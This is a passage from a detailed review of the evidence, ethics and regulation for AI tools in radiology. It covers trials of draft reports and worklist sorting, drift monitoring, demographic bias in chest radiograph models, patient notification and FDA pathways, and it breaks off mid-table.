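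The fall in waiting time is even harder to attribute to the AI. Sorting a list moves some patients forward and others back, so it can't shorten the wait for everyone, yet the wait for normal radiographs also fell by about 90%. Faster reporting explains some of this, but probably not most of it. Divided equally, the radiographs would come to about 132 per radiologist. Even at 4 minutes each, a radiologist would finish them in less than nine hours, and a typical radiograph would wait less than four and a half hours. The median wait without AI was more than 11 hours. Much of that wait probably came from other duties or breaks that the second session did not include. Sridharan and colleagues warn against reading the figure as the time a patient waits.

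Sorting by AI changed the order of cases as intended. Without AI, critical cases waited about as long as normal ones. With AI, the median time to a finished report was 19 minutes for critical cases and 64 minutes for normal ones, although there were only 28 critical cases.

The researchers did not measure accuracy. They note that radiologists removed at least one AI finding in 47% of cases, which suggests they were not accepting the output blindly. But the radiologists added a finding in only 3% of cases. The software may have rarely missed anything, or radiologists who finish a normal report in 12 seconds may rarely look for what it missed. The second possibility needs testing because readers in the mammography experiments described earlier coped better with false marks than with missing ones.

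Sridharan and colleagues cite two studies that also suggest caution. A randomised trial of AI-assisted chest radiograph reading in an emergency department found no significant gain in efficiency, and in the other study AI slowed the reading of prostate MRI.

### Randomly assigned radiologists

In the Janus-Pro-CXR trial, Bai and colleagues used a computer-generated sequence and sealed envelopes to randomly assign 20 junior radiologists to work with or without the model's drafts. For each of the 296 patients, one radiologist from each group reported the chest radiograph. This design removes both of the selection problems at Northwestern, because the radiologists did not choose their group and both groups read the same radiographs.

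| Outcome | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Average reporting time | 147.6 seconds | 120.6 seconds |
| Average quality score (out of 5) | 4.12 | 4.36 |
| Patients reported as having pneumonia | 36.1% | 52.4% |

Reporting time fell by 18.3%. Five experienced radiologists scored quality without knowing which reports the model had written. The junior radiologists inevitably knew whether they had a draft, and some may have worked faster because they knew what the trial was about.

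The researchers' statistics make the results look more certain than they are. They give a 95% interval of 19 to 35 seconds for the time saved, based on 296 patients. But they randomised radiologists, and there were only 10 in each group. If the AI group happened to include more of the naturally fast ones, its reports would have been quicker without any help. When radiologists' personal averages vary with a standard deviation of s, the margin of error from this source alone is about:

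2.1 × s × √(1/10 + 1/10)

A difference of 27 seconds exceeds the margin of 19 seconds if s is 20 seconds, but if s is 30, the margin is 28 seconds and the whole difference could be due to chance. The three radiologists in Munich averaged 72, 134 and 143 seconds without AI, so differences of this size do occur, although they are probably smaller among juniors with similar experience. Timing each radiologist without AI before the trial and adjusting for that speed would have reduced the uncertainty.

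The juniors reported pneumonia in about 155 of the 296 patients when they used AI, and in about 107 when they didn't. Bai and colleagues suggest that the drafts gave the juniors the confidence to replace tentative descriptions with definite ones. Without CT scans or laboratory tests to confirm the diagnoses, nobody knows how many of the additional cases were real. The additional diagnoses might have led some patients to receive treatment they needed and others to receive unnecessary antibiotics.

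Senior radiologists reviewed every report, which protected patients but means the quality scores describe the juniors' work rather than the reports patients received. If the seniors would have corrected the weaker reports anyway, the benefit of AI would be less work for the seniors. Bai and colleagues consider this likely but did not measure it.

Excluding poor images and patients with previous chest radiographs also made conditions easier than on a normal working day. Even so, the model's own reports were not good enough to use on their own. When five experts compared them with the unaided juniors' reports, a majority preferred the model's in only 30% of cases.

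The best evidence for a vision-language model comes from eye care. *The rise of multimodal foundation models in medicine and ophthalmology* (Ashraf, Adams and colleagues, 2026) discusses a randomised trial of EyeFM, a model trained on 14.5 million eye images and accompanying clinical text. The trial included 668 participants at a retinal screening centre in China and 16 ophthalmologists, half of whom were assisted by the model. The assisted doctors made the correct diagnosis, as established by experts, in 92.2% of cases, compared with 75.4% for the others. They also wrote reports 63 seconds faster on average, according to AlphaGalileo's *Ophthalmic Foundation Models*.

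Patients in the EyeFM group were also more likely to follow advice. 70% followed the advice on managing their condition, compared with 49% in the other group, and 34% followed advice to see a specialist, compared with 20%. Ashraf and colleagues point out that the trial had only one centre, involved mainly middle-aged people and common retinal diseases, and did not follow patients long enough to see whether fewer lost their sight. With eight doctors in each group, differences between individual doctors could also have affected the results, although a gain of nearly 17 points is harder to explain that way than a gain of a few seconds.

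Some randomised trials don't involve live patients. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, 97 participants diagnosed written cases with or without AI. Such a trial can show whether AI improves diagnosis of written cases, but not whether it still helps when clinicians are interrupted, have incomplete records or have many patients waiting.

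### Faster reports without faster diagnosis

LungIMPACT, the largest of these trials, tested whether moving suspicious radiographs up the reading list speeds lung cancer diagnosis. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) analysed 93,326 chest radiographs that primary care staff had requested at five English hospital trusts. The software was Qure.ai's qXR, according to AuntMinnie's *Study finds that AI fails to speed lung cancer diagnosis*. qXR detects and marks abnormalities but does not draft reports.

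*Implementing AI innovation in radiology departments in the English NHS* describes how researchers randomised weekdays in blocks, rather than individual patients, to AI sorting or the usual order. This suits a shared reading list, where moving one patient up pushes others down. If both groups had been on the same list, the AI group could have gained time by delaying the other group.

| Median time from the radiograph | Usual order | AI sorting |
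|---|---|---|
| To the report | 47 hours | 34 hours |
| To a CT scan | 53 days | 53 days |
| To a lung cancer diagnosis | 46 days | 44 days |
| To the start of treatment | 72.5 days | 76 days |

Only the first difference was statistically significant. Cancer stage at diagnosis also did not differ significantly. The result for CT scans is precise, but only 558 patients had lung cancer, so the time to diagnosis could have been up to 17% shorter or 16% longer with AI sorting.

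The size of the delays explains the result. AI sorting saved 13 hours, about 1% of a 46-day wait, so the saving would hardly have mattered even if patients had kept all of it. In UCLH BRC's *AI-driven prioritisation of abnormal chest X-rays*, an account from the research centre at the hospital that led the trial, Woznitza blames the steps after the report, including the CT appointment, the clinic visit and the meeting of specialists. English guidance calls for a CT scan within 72 hours of a suspicious radiograph, but only 477 patients in the whole trial had one that quickly.

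In an earlier, smaller trial by some of the same researchers, radiographers reported the image immediately and sent patients with suspicious findings for a CT scan the same day. The median time to a lung cancer diagnosis fell from 63 days to 32, which suggests that this approach might work. Woznitza and colleagues argue that requiring the same immediate action after an AI alert in LungIMPACT would have changed the whole pathway, making it impossible to tell how much of the benefit came from the AI. LungIMPACT is therefore a fair test of adding AI sorting to an unchanged service, which is what a hospital buying such software is likely to do. An alert from a vision-language model would be subject to the same delays.

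### Missed disease and patient outcomes

LungIMPACT also provides evidence on missed disease, which few studies do, because the researchers looked for later cancer diagnoses even in patients whose radiographs no one had thought abnormal.

| Radiologist's report | AI result | Patients with lung cancer | Median time to diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | Abnormal | 450 | 38 days |
| Abnormal | Normal | 22 | 50 days |
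| Normal | Abnormal | 53 | 106 days |
| Normal | Normal | 33 | 177 days |

The 53 patients whose radiographs only the AI marked as abnormal are the most interesting group, because some of them might have been diagnosed earlier. But "abnormal" covers any finding, so the software may have marked an enlarged heart and missed the tumour. The software was also available on days without AI sorting, so radiologists may have seen some of these marks and dismissed them.

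The last row is probably an undercount. The researchers stopped following patients on 5 June 2025, 156 days after the last radiographs. The known cancers that both the radiologist and the AI had missed took a median of 177 days to diagnose, so others were probably diagnosed after follow-up ended.

More AI findings also require more checking. The AI and the radiologist disagreed on 28,261 radiographs, or 30% of the total. According to the abstract, expert review identified actionable findings in 6,750 of these, but that number includes 1,756 that nobody reviewed. The table of recommendations lists 4,994, which is 19% of the 26,505 reviewed. In 672 cases the experts recommended a CT scan and referral for suspected lung cancer, and 232 of those patients had it.

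Showing that AI reduces missed cancers would take an even larger trial. Radiologists' reports were normal for 86 of the 558 patients with cancer, or 15%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 15% to 10%, a trial would need about 680 patients with lung cancer in each group. At LungIMPACT's rate of one cancer in 167 radiographs, it would need about 114,000 radiographs per group. Some of these cancers are invisible on a radiograph, which limits how far any reader could reduce the proportion missed.

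No comparable evidence exists for draft reports. Neither Huang and colleagues nor Bai and colleagues followed patients to see what the reports had missed. In the Janus-Pro-CXR trial, follow-up would not have shown how AI affected patients' health, because every patient had one report written with AI and one without. The Northwestern study covered just over five months, too short to show whether radiologists check drafts less carefully after a year or two.

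A trial could fill part of this gap by randomly assigning days or reporting rooms to work with or without AI drafts, then searching all patients' records for new diagnoses over the following year. The search would need to include patients with normal reports, because a later diagnosis would be the only sign that a draft had wrongly described a radiograph as normal.

### Detecting drift after go-live

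A model's performance can drift, or gradually change, even after a successful trial. A hospital that keeps a log like Northwestern's can watch for drift with a control chart, a method from factory quality control.

The hospital chooses something to count, such as the share of drafts that radiologists sign without changing a finding, and measures its usual level p over a stable period. If there are n drafts a week and nothing has changed, the weekly share should nearly always stay within these limits:

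p ± 3√(p(1 − p)/n)

If the usual share is 60% and there are 500 drafts a week, the limits are about 53% and 67%. Chance alone would put the share outside these limits about once in seven years, so a week outside them is worth investigating.

A fault at one hospital may not show up on an overall chart. Suppose the 500 drafts come from 12 hospitals of equal size, and new image processing at one of them cuts that hospital's share from 60% to 40%. The overall share falls by less than two points, well within the limits. A weekly chart for that hospital alone would not show the fault either, because with only 42 drafts its lower limit is 37%. Over four weeks the lower limit rises to 49%, and the 40% share falls below it. Hospitals therefore need separate charts for each site or scanner, and smaller sites need longer periods.

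Drift in a rare alert takes longer to detect. Northwestern's software normally raised about one alert a day, so a week without any would be a clear warning that it had stopped working. A fall in sensitivity from 73% to 50% would be much harder to notice. Even if the hospital knew the original sensitivity exactly, it would need about 33 true cases for an 80% chance of detecting the fall, and Northwestern took 80 days to see that many.

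A chart also doesn't show why a figure changed. Radiologists may edit more drafts in winter because more patients have pneumonia, so the hospital should compare each month with the same month a year earlier. Radiologists may also edit less because the drafts have improved or because they are checking less carefully. To find out which, the hospital can have radiologists report a random sample of cases each month without seeing the drafts, then compare those reports with the ones written from drafts. With 100 cases a month and an error rate of 5%, the margin of error is about four points, so one month's sample will reveal only a large change. Combining a year of samples reduces the margin to just over one point.

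If the figures suggest a real decline, the hospital can return the model to shadow deployment, in which the model continues to run but radiologists report without its drafts. Staff can then compare the model's output with the radiologists' reports until they find the cause.

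## Ethical review before use

A hospital needs approval before it runs a model on live patients. For studies, a research ethics committee, called an institutional review board in the United States, weighs the risks to participants against the value of the results and decides whether researchers need consent. A hospital governance committee decides whether to adopt a product for ordinary care, on what conditions, and when to withdraw it.

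The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a standards group, describe the second kind of committee in their joint guidance, *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*. The committee could include managers, clinicians, specialists in compliance, data privacy and safety reporting, and people who represent the needs of staff and patients. A hospital can give the job to an existing committee, but its governing board should receive regular updates.

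### Research or quality improvement?

US rules define research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalizable knowledge. Quality improvement aims to make care better at one hospital and usually doesn't need ethics committee review. The distinction is hard to apply to AI. A hospital that introduces AI-drafted reports and times its radiologists for its own purposes is doing quality improvement, but it is probably doing research if it plans to publish the timings as evidence for other hospitals. Patients face the same risk in both cases, and a hospital that measures nothing may receive the least scrutiny.

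An outside board, the Western-Copernicus Group, approved Northwestern Medicine's study of draft reports and waived consent because of what Huang and colleagues call the "minimal risk of data collection". US rules allow a waiver if the study poses no more than minimal risk, researchers could not practicably do it without the waiver, and the waiver does not harm participants' rights or welfare.

There is a good case for the waiver. A radiologist remained responsible for every report, as before. The comparison of reporting times drew on 14,460 patients, and asking each of them for consent would have been a huge task for a study that mostly analysed records. Patients who consent may also differ from those who refuse or are too ill to answer, so a study limited to volunteers could miss the people most at risk.

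One objection to the board's decision is that its stated reason covers the data collection but not the drafts. The risk to a patient is that a radiologist signs an incorrect draft, and experiments with wrong advice show that a human check does not remove that risk. The study was partly meant to find out whether drafts made reports worse, so a board that calls the risk minimal beforehand is assuming part of the answer.

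One could reply that Northwestern was already introducing the drafts in stages, so the board only had to judge the study of them. That is reasonable if a governance committee has examined the drafts themselves, but each body might assume the other has done so. Notifying patients and letting them opt out would address part of the objection with little effort.

A waiver is easier to justify for shadow deployment, because the output never reaches the people treating the patient. But this also means they may miss an early warning. Northwestern's hidden alerts for collapsed lungs were usually ready long before the radiologist's call. A board should decide in advance whether anyone will look at such alerts during the study, and when that person would have to act on one.

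### Measuring a gap in missed diagnoses

Reviewers also have to ask whether a model misses disease more often in some groups of patients than in others. The missed-diagnosis rate, or false-negative rate, is the share of patients with the disease whom the model misses (1 minus the sensitivity). The gap between two groups is the difference in their missed-diagnosis rates.

Suppose a hospital tests a model on 250 patients with pneumonia:

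| | Patients with pneumonia | Missed | Missed-diagnosis rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 200 | 20 | 10% |
| Group B | 50 | 10 | 20% |
| Total | 250 | 30 | 12% |

The model misses pneumonia twice as often in group B, but the overall rate of 12% hides this because most of the patients are in group A. The 10-point gap is also uncertain. Its 95% margin of error is:

1.96 × √(0.1 × 0.9/200 + 0.2 × 0.8/50) ≈ 0.12

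The true gap could therefore range from slightly below zero to about 22 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between rates of 10% and 20%, the hospital would need about 200 patients with pneumonia in each group.

### What researchers have found in chest radiograph models

*Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* drew attention to this problem in earlier image-only models. In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) looked for it in CheXzero, which was trained on radiographs paired with their reports. CheXzero scores how well an image matches a text prompt but does not write reports, so the results apply to report-writing models only by analogy.

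CheXzero matched or beat three radiologists in accuracy on three findings in 666 radiographs from Stanford, but its missed-diagnosis rates differed more between demographic groups than theirs did. On the much larger MIMIC collection from Boston, it wrongly cleared women, Black patients and people aged 18 to 40 more often than others. It did so even more often for some combinations of these groups, such as Black women.

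In a Spanish collection, the gap between women and men exceeded 5 points for 31 of 48 findings and reached 24 points for multiple nodules. Gaps between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80 were larger, exceeding 20 points for 45 of the 48. The age gap for breathing tubes in the neck was 100 points, which means that the model missed every case in one age group and none in the other, probably because at least one of the groups had very few patients.

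The comparison with radiologists is less certain than the reported p-values suggest. Yang and colleagues report values as small as 10⁻²⁰⁶, which 666 radiographs could hardly support. They probably treated 1,000 random resamples of the same radiographs as separate evidence. The gaps may well be real, but these p-values don't show how likely they are to be due to chance.

Yang and colleagues also found that groups with more missed disease tended to have fewer false alarms. One explanation is that a model scores some groups lower than others but reports disease above the same cut-off score for all of them. Suppose it scores everyone in group B, sick or well, 0.1 lower than similar patients in group A. With a cut-off of 0.5 for both groups, it misses more disease in group B and raises fewer false alarms there. Lowering the cut-off for group B to 0.4 would remove both differences without retraining.

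Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, tested this explanation on 117 chest radiograph classifiers. They compared how well each model ranked patients with a finding above those without it, and how often it raised false alarms at a shared cut-off. At the two hospitals that recorded race, no model's ranking accuracy differed significantly between racial groups. But false alarm rates differed significantly for 107 models at the Boston hospital, typically by 12 per 100 radiographs without the finding, and for 54 models at Stanford, typically by 6 per 100.

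The study supports checking the cut-off before retraining a model, but it does not prove that the models rank all groups equally well. In Boston, the typical test could have failed to detect a ranking difference of up to about 8 percentage points. Racial differences in sensitivity, and therefore in missed diagnoses, were not significant at either hospital, so the clearest harm here was unnecessary follow-up.

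When Lotfinia and colleagues combined the patients from both hospitals, the typical racial difference in false alarms rose to 21 per 100, partly because the hospitals had different racial mixes. A supplier's pooled figure may therefore be a poor guide to the gap at a particular hospital.

Separate cut-offs also raise an ethical problem, because the hospital would have to record each patient's race and deliberately use it to treat identical scores differently. They also can't be applied to a model that only writes text, since it has no cut-off to adjust.

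Age may deserve more attention than it usually gets. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues, 2025) compared six models that match images with text. It found clear performance gaps between age groups and smaller ones by sex and race, although the results for Asian patients were erratic because there were few cases. Five of the six models also detected collapsed lungs better when the radiograph showed a chest drain, the tube that treats the condition. Patients with an undiagnosed collapse have no drain, so these models worked less well for the people who most needed the diagnosis.

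### When a small gap is misleading

Evidence on models that write text is more mixed. *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models for Cardiopulmonary Findings on Chest Radiographs* (Haupt, Bischoff and colleagues, 2026) tested three commercial models on men and women of similar ages. Most differences between the sexes were small. In the largest, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly cleared 49% of men without an enlarged heart but only 41% of women without one. With 27 comparisons between the sexes, chance alone could produce one or two apparent differences.

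The same study shows why a small gap between groups isn't enough. GPT-5.4 missed 96% of patients with fluid in the lungs, which left little room for a gap between the sexes. *FairLLaVA* (2026) presents a method for making report-writing models fairer. In its tests, the general-purpose model Qwen2.5-7B had the smallest gaps in report quality by race and age, but it scored 16 overall, against 34 for the model trained with the new method. A committee should therefore look at each group's error rate as well as the difference between groups.

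A gap can be large without being statistically significant. *Scaling medical imaging report generation with multimodal reinforcement learning* found no significant difference in report quality by sex, age or race, and took this as a sign of equitable performance. Yet reports averaged 1.13 on the paper's scale for white women and 0.92 for non-white women, about a fifth lower. The test may have included too few patients to show whether this difference was real or due to chance.

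Some researchers instead keep the case the same and change only the patient's stated race or sex. Horiuchi, Tatekawa and colleagues did this with 286 published cases and three commercial models in *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* (2026). They found 14 significant differences in accuracy and concluded that the models were biased. But they made 288 comparisons without correcting for the number of tests, and chance alone would produce about 14 significant differences at the usual 5% threshold.

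They also suggest that asking for step-by-step reasoning may reduce bias, because none of the 14 differences occurred with that prompt. This evidence is weak because many of the comparisons reused the same answers, so chance differences would tend to cluster.

In *Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models*, Saravi, Winkler and colleagues (2026) showed three models 705 dental radiographs with different race and sex labels. The effects of the labels were too consistent to attribute to chance, but very small. Labelling a patient as Black raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's recommended treatment by 0.026 on a five-point scale of invasiveness, equivalent to moving 26 patients in 1,000 up one level. The three models agreed on the diagnosis little more than chance would predict, so the choice of model affected patients far more than the label did. Saravi and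 colleagues did not check which recommendations were correct.

Leaving race out of the prompt would remove the label's effect but not necessarily a gap that comes from the image. Yang and colleagues could predict a patient's race from CheXzero's internal features well above chance, while radiologists viewing the same images did barely better than guessing. This doesn't prove that CheXzero used race to make its diagnoses.

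Changing the training data can reduce disparities between patient groups. *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models* (2025) reports that training first on artificial radiographs reduced the largest gap in wrongly cleared patients between groups defined by sex and race from 26 points to 21 in the MIMIC data. A 21-point gap would still be hard to defend to the patients it disadvantages.

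### Privacy

A hospital may train its own model on patients' records, as Northwestern did, or send records to an outside company each time it wants a draft. For the second case, Joint Commission and CHAI advise US hospitals to send only the minimum data the task needs. An earlier report or a fuller history may improve a multimodal model's draft, but it also reveals more about the patient. A committee can ask the supplier to show how much accuracy each extra item adds.

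Removing names reduces the risk of identifying patients but does not eliminate it, because a report may mention a relative or a workplace, and the image itself contains information about the patient's age, sex and race. US health privacy rules no longer apply to data that a hospital has properly de-identified, but the Joint Commission and CHAI still recommend a contract that forbids re-identification, limits how the company may use the data and lets the hospital audit the company.

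The contract must also state whether the company may train future models on the images and who profits if it does. Patients who accept a hospital using their scans to treat them may object to a company selling a product built from those scans. A hospital can avoid sending the images out by running the model on its own network, as in the Janus-Pro-CXR trial, but it must secure and maintain the computer itself.

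### Who answers for an error in a signed report?

The person who signs an imaging report is currently accountable for it. According to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a 2026 review about ultrasound, no framework transfers any share of accountability to software. Who signs varies by country. In the United States a physician signs the final report, while in the United Kingdom suitably trained sonographers can issue some reports themselves.

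Holding the signer responsible for the report is a clear rule, and it gives the signer a strong reason to check the draft. It is less fair when other people have made checking difficult. Suppose a draft leaves out a small collapsed lung and the radiologist signs it. The radiologist should have looked, but the hospital may have cut the time allowed for each report because it expected the drafts to save time, and the supplier may have known that the model often missed small collapses. Holding only the radiologist responsible would give the hospital and the supplier little reason to fix either problem.

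The opposite case, where a radiologist dismisses an AI finding that later proves to be cancer, is harder. The stored output then becomes evidence against the radiologist. This could have happened with the 53 LungIMPACT patients with lung cancer whose radiographs only the software had marked as abnormal. Even if a mark had nothing to do with the cancer, a court would want to know why the radiologist rejected it. Radiologists who fear this may accept doubtful findings to protect themselves, which would lead to more unnecessary scans.

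A governance committee can't settle the law, but before the first draft appears it can set a minimum reading time, require the supplier to disclose known weaknesses and require each draft to be kept with the signed report. It can also agree on how radiologists should record a reason for rejecting an urgent finding.

### Telling patients

The Joint Commission and CHAI advise hospitals to notify patients "when appropriate" if AI directly affects their care, and to obtain consent "where and when relevant". This leaves each hospital to decide when to do either. In an announcement, Hackensack Meridian Health (2026), a New Jersey hospital network, tells patients that they can ask their care team how AI may support their care. This helps only patients who already suspect that AI is involved. The announcement opens with a summary labelled "AI generated", and a radiology report could carry a similar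 label.

The main argument for telling patients that AI was used is that the information is about their own care, and some would want to ask for a second reading. Hospitals that don't tell patients also risk losing their trust if they find out later. On the other side, doctors don't tell patients when they use dictation software or start from a trainee's draft. If every report carries a warning, patients may ignore it, or may worry about a report that a radiologist has checked carefully.

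How much a hospital should tell patients about a model could reasonably depend on what the model does. If it only reorders a reading list, a general notice may be enough. If it drafts a report that a radiologist edits and signs, the report should mention this. If no clinician reviews the result, patients have a much stronger claim to be told beforehand and to choose a human reading instead.

Staff also have to be able to answer patients' questions about AI tools. Healthcare Dive cites an American Medical Association survey in which more than 80% of physicians used AI professionally, and a Wolters Kluwer report in which only 27% of clinicians said they knew how their organisation was handling AI governance. If a patient asked who had approved a tool, the other 73% would struggle to answer.

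### What the main guidance asks for

Hospitals can draw on several sets of voluntary guidance. WHO's *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health* (2024) focuses on large multimodal models. It has more than 40 recommendations, according to Medical Laboratory Observer's *WHO releases AI ethics and governance guidance for large multi-modal models*. The FUTURE-AI guideline, which BMJ published in 2025, describes what makes a medical AI tool trustworthy. The Joint Commission and CHAI guidance, which CHAI (2025) announced in September 2025, covers how hospitals use such tools.

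| | WHO | FUTURE-AI | Joint Commission and CHAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who should act | Governments, technology companies and healthcare providers | People who develop, test or use medical AI | US healthcare organisations |
| What they should do | Among other things, governments should offer developers public computing power and data in return for following ethical principles | Make tools fair, universal, traceable, usable, robust and explainable | Set up governance, protect data, inform patients, monitor tools, report incidents, check for bias and train staff |

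Much of the WHO guidance concerns matters a hospital committee can do little about, such as public computing power. The WHO's warnings against automation bias and against delegating clinical judgement to a model without supervision are more useful to the committee. FUTURE-AI helps it judge the product, and the Joint Commission and CHAI guidance helps it organise its own work.

The Joint Commission and CHAI want hospitals to ask suppliers how they tested for bias, on which populations, and whether they will validate the tool on a local sample. They set no limit on the gap between groups, so a committee has to choose one itself, preferably before it sees the results.

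WHO still lists its guidance among the current documents on its *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence for Health* page. In the United States, CHAI published more detailed playbooks in May 2026, and the Joint Commission launched a voluntary certification in June. According to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*, the certification covers how an organisation governs AI and does not approve individual products. A certified hospital could therefore still use a model with little evidence behind it.

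The 2025 guidance also recommends that hospitals report AI-related incidents confidentially to an independent body, so that others can learn from them. Incident reporting is not a main heading in the certification or the playbooks, though it may come under monitoring. Neglecting it would be a loss, because a rare error may look like an isolated accident until several hospitals share their reports.

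There is little evidence yet of how closely hospitals follow any of this. Hackensack Meridian Health became the first health system to earn the certification in July 2026. CHAI's chief executive told Healthcare Dive that many of its members were preparing to apply, but he has an interest in the scheme's success. Certification shows that a hospital has policies and monitoring in place, but finding out whether its patients come to less harm would require comparing it with other hospitals.

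### Does review cost patients a benefit?

Delay can harm patients too. At the rate of correct alerts in Northwestern's shadow deployment, about 55 patients would miss an early warning of an urgent collapsed lung during six months of extra review. Thirunavukarasu and colleagues expect that vision-language models could also shorten waits and give more patients access to expert care. Committees have a reason to be too cautious, because people may blame them for harm from a tool they approved but rarely notice the patients who would have benefited from a tool still under review.

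This argument is strong when good evidence shows a benefit, but most of these models lack such evidence. Thirunavukarasu and colleagues warn that the impressive results come mostly from retrospective studies, often small ones. In LungIMPACT, AI sorting sped up reports but did not lead to earlier cancer diagnoses, so a hospital that delayed it would have done those patients little or no harm. Nobody measured whether the 55 patients in the example would have received treatment sooner. A software fault can also affect every patient the software screens.

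But much of the delay is avoidable. Hackensack Meridian Health's certification took three weeks because it had already had an AI governance system for four years. A standing committee with a fixed list of questions can work faster than one that starts over with each product. The Joint Commission and CHAI recommend closer monitoring for tools that influence clinical decisions than for those that help with paperwork, and a committee could scale its initial review the same way.

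While the committee works, the hospital can also run the model in shadow deployment to gather evidence from its own patients. If the results are good, the committee can approve the model for a few radiologists first, and set a date for the next review and an error rate at which use must stop.

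## What regulators require

Before a hospital committee considers a product, a regulator usually has to decide whether a company may sell it for a stated medical purpose. Several models in the studies described earlier do not have that permission. AIRead and Harrison.Rad 1.5, for example, are for research only.

### When software is a device in the United States

In the United States, software is a medical device if its maker intends it to help diagnose, treat or prevent disease. Congress has excluded some software, including administrative programs, such as those that only schedule scans, and certain decision-support tools that let clinicians review the basis for their recommendations. The exclusion for decision support does not cover software that analyses medical images. A model that drafts a report from a radiograph is therefore a device, even if a radiologist checks every sentence.

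Commercial chatbots are currently outside the remit of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), according to MedTech Dive. A radiologist who uploads a scan to one is using a product the FDA has never reviewed for that purpose.

A company that wants to sell a device has three main routes. The most common for imaging software is 510(k) clearance, for which the company must show that its product is substantially equivalent to a predicate, a device already legally on sale. The two must have the same intended use, and any difference in technology must not raise different questions of safety or effectiveness. If a device of low to moderate risk has no predicate, the company can make a De Novo request, and the device can then serve as a predicate for others. High-risk devices need premarket approval, for which the company must prove safety and effectiveness directly.

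To support a 510(k) application for software that detects findings, companies usually submit accuracy results on stored images and often a reader study, in which clinicians interpret cases with and without the software. They don't have to show that patients are diagnosed earlier or live longer. LungIMPACT tested software of this general kind and found faster reports but no earlier cancer diagnoses. The evidence usually submitted for clearance would not have shown that diagnoses came no earlier.

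FDA's Breakthrough Device Designation gives a company more contact with FDA reviewers and puts its application ahead of others, but the company must still meet the usual standard for authorisation before it can sell the device. A company can apply for the designation if its device could diagnose or treat a life-threatening or irreversibly debilitating condition more effectively than existing options and meets a further criterion, such as having no approved alternative.

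### One clearance and two designations

Three announcements from 2026 are easy to confuse, because all three products interpret radiographs and rest on foundation models.

| Product | What it produces | FDA decision |
|---|---|---|
| DeepHealth Chest XRay | Marks on the image for four categories of finding | 510(k) clearance, announced in September |
| Aidoc First Read | Draft report text for chest radiographs | Breakthrough Designation, announced in June |
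| Harrison.ai's drafting software | Draft reports from images, history and earlier reports | Breakthrough Designation, announced in November |

DeepHealth's product marks suspected nodules, consolidation, and abnormalities of the mediastinum, the roots of the lungs and the space around the lungs, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026). Hall (2026) reports in *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod* that the clearance is for adjunctive use, meaning alongside the radiologist's own reading. DeepHealth describes the underlying model as a platform for further "interactive experiences", which would be new functions that this clearance does not cover.

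Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026) notes that Aidoc's wider platform supports care at nearly 2,000 hospitals and has analysed more than 120 million patient cases. These figures describe the company's reach and don't measure the accuracy of First Read's drafts.

Harrison.ai reports results for its own software in a press release, *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026). In a pilot reader study, the software's draft reports cut reporting time by 49%. In an internal test covering 14 kinds of urgent or important finding, the drafts included an average of 63% of the abnormalities that an unaided radiologist had missed. The 63% figure doesn't measure the overall effect on safety, because it doesn't account for false findings in the same drafts or true findings that a radiologist would have rejected.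 The company states that the software is for investigational use only.

According to the same release, 16% of Breakthrough devices have reached marketing authorisation. Some of the rest were designated recently and are still in development, so the other 84% have not all failed. But a hospital that plans its budget around a designated product may wait years for it or never get it.

No report-drafting device appears to have reached the US market yet. A spokesperson for the Department of Health and Human Services told MedTech Dive in September 2026 that FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, but none that used generative AI. The DeepHealth clearance is consistent with this, since a foundation model can mark an image without generating text.

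An earlier clearance complicates the statement. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes software from UpDoc, cleared in December 2025, that uses a language model to talk to patients between visits. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, says the clinical decisions come from a fixed protocol inside the software. The discrepancy may be due to how FDA defines a generative AI device. For a 2024 advisory meeting, FDA described a generative AI-enabled device as one in which generative AI is "integral to the device's output or functionality", according to DataGuidance. The agency may not consider the conversation integral when the decisions come from a fixed protocol. Software that drafts reports would be hard to exclude on that ground, because the generated text is its output.

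### FDA's discussion paper

On 18 August 2026, FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper with 26 questions about how it might regulate these devices. The paper is neither draft nor final guidance. According to FDA's page for it, the paper proposes no change in policy and does not set out what evidence the agency expects in applications. FDA also leaves open whether it has the legal power to do what the paper describes.

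Formal FDA policy on generative AI devices could take months or years, according to the law firm Covington's alert *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). FDA published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, but the main guidance came years later. In the meantime, it made policy through individual decisions. If it does so again, other companies may learn more about the required evidence from the first clearance of a report-drafting device than from the new discussion paper.

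Risk depends on how independently a function acts and on how serious the consequences are, from limited to severe, if someone relies on a wrong output. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) lists four levels of independence: information that directs no action, information that directs an action, action under a clinician's supervision, and fully autonomous action. A score for future heart disease directs no action, while a strongly worded recommendation to go to an emergency department directs one. Prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat is less risky than starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke, even with the same supervision.

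The FDA's examples of taking action include assigning a diagnosis, which makes a draft report hard to classify. The table below gives one interpretation of how the axes would apply to a tool that drafts chest radiograph reports.

| Output | Independence | Consequence if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "Old healed rib fracture" | Information, directs no action | Usually limited |
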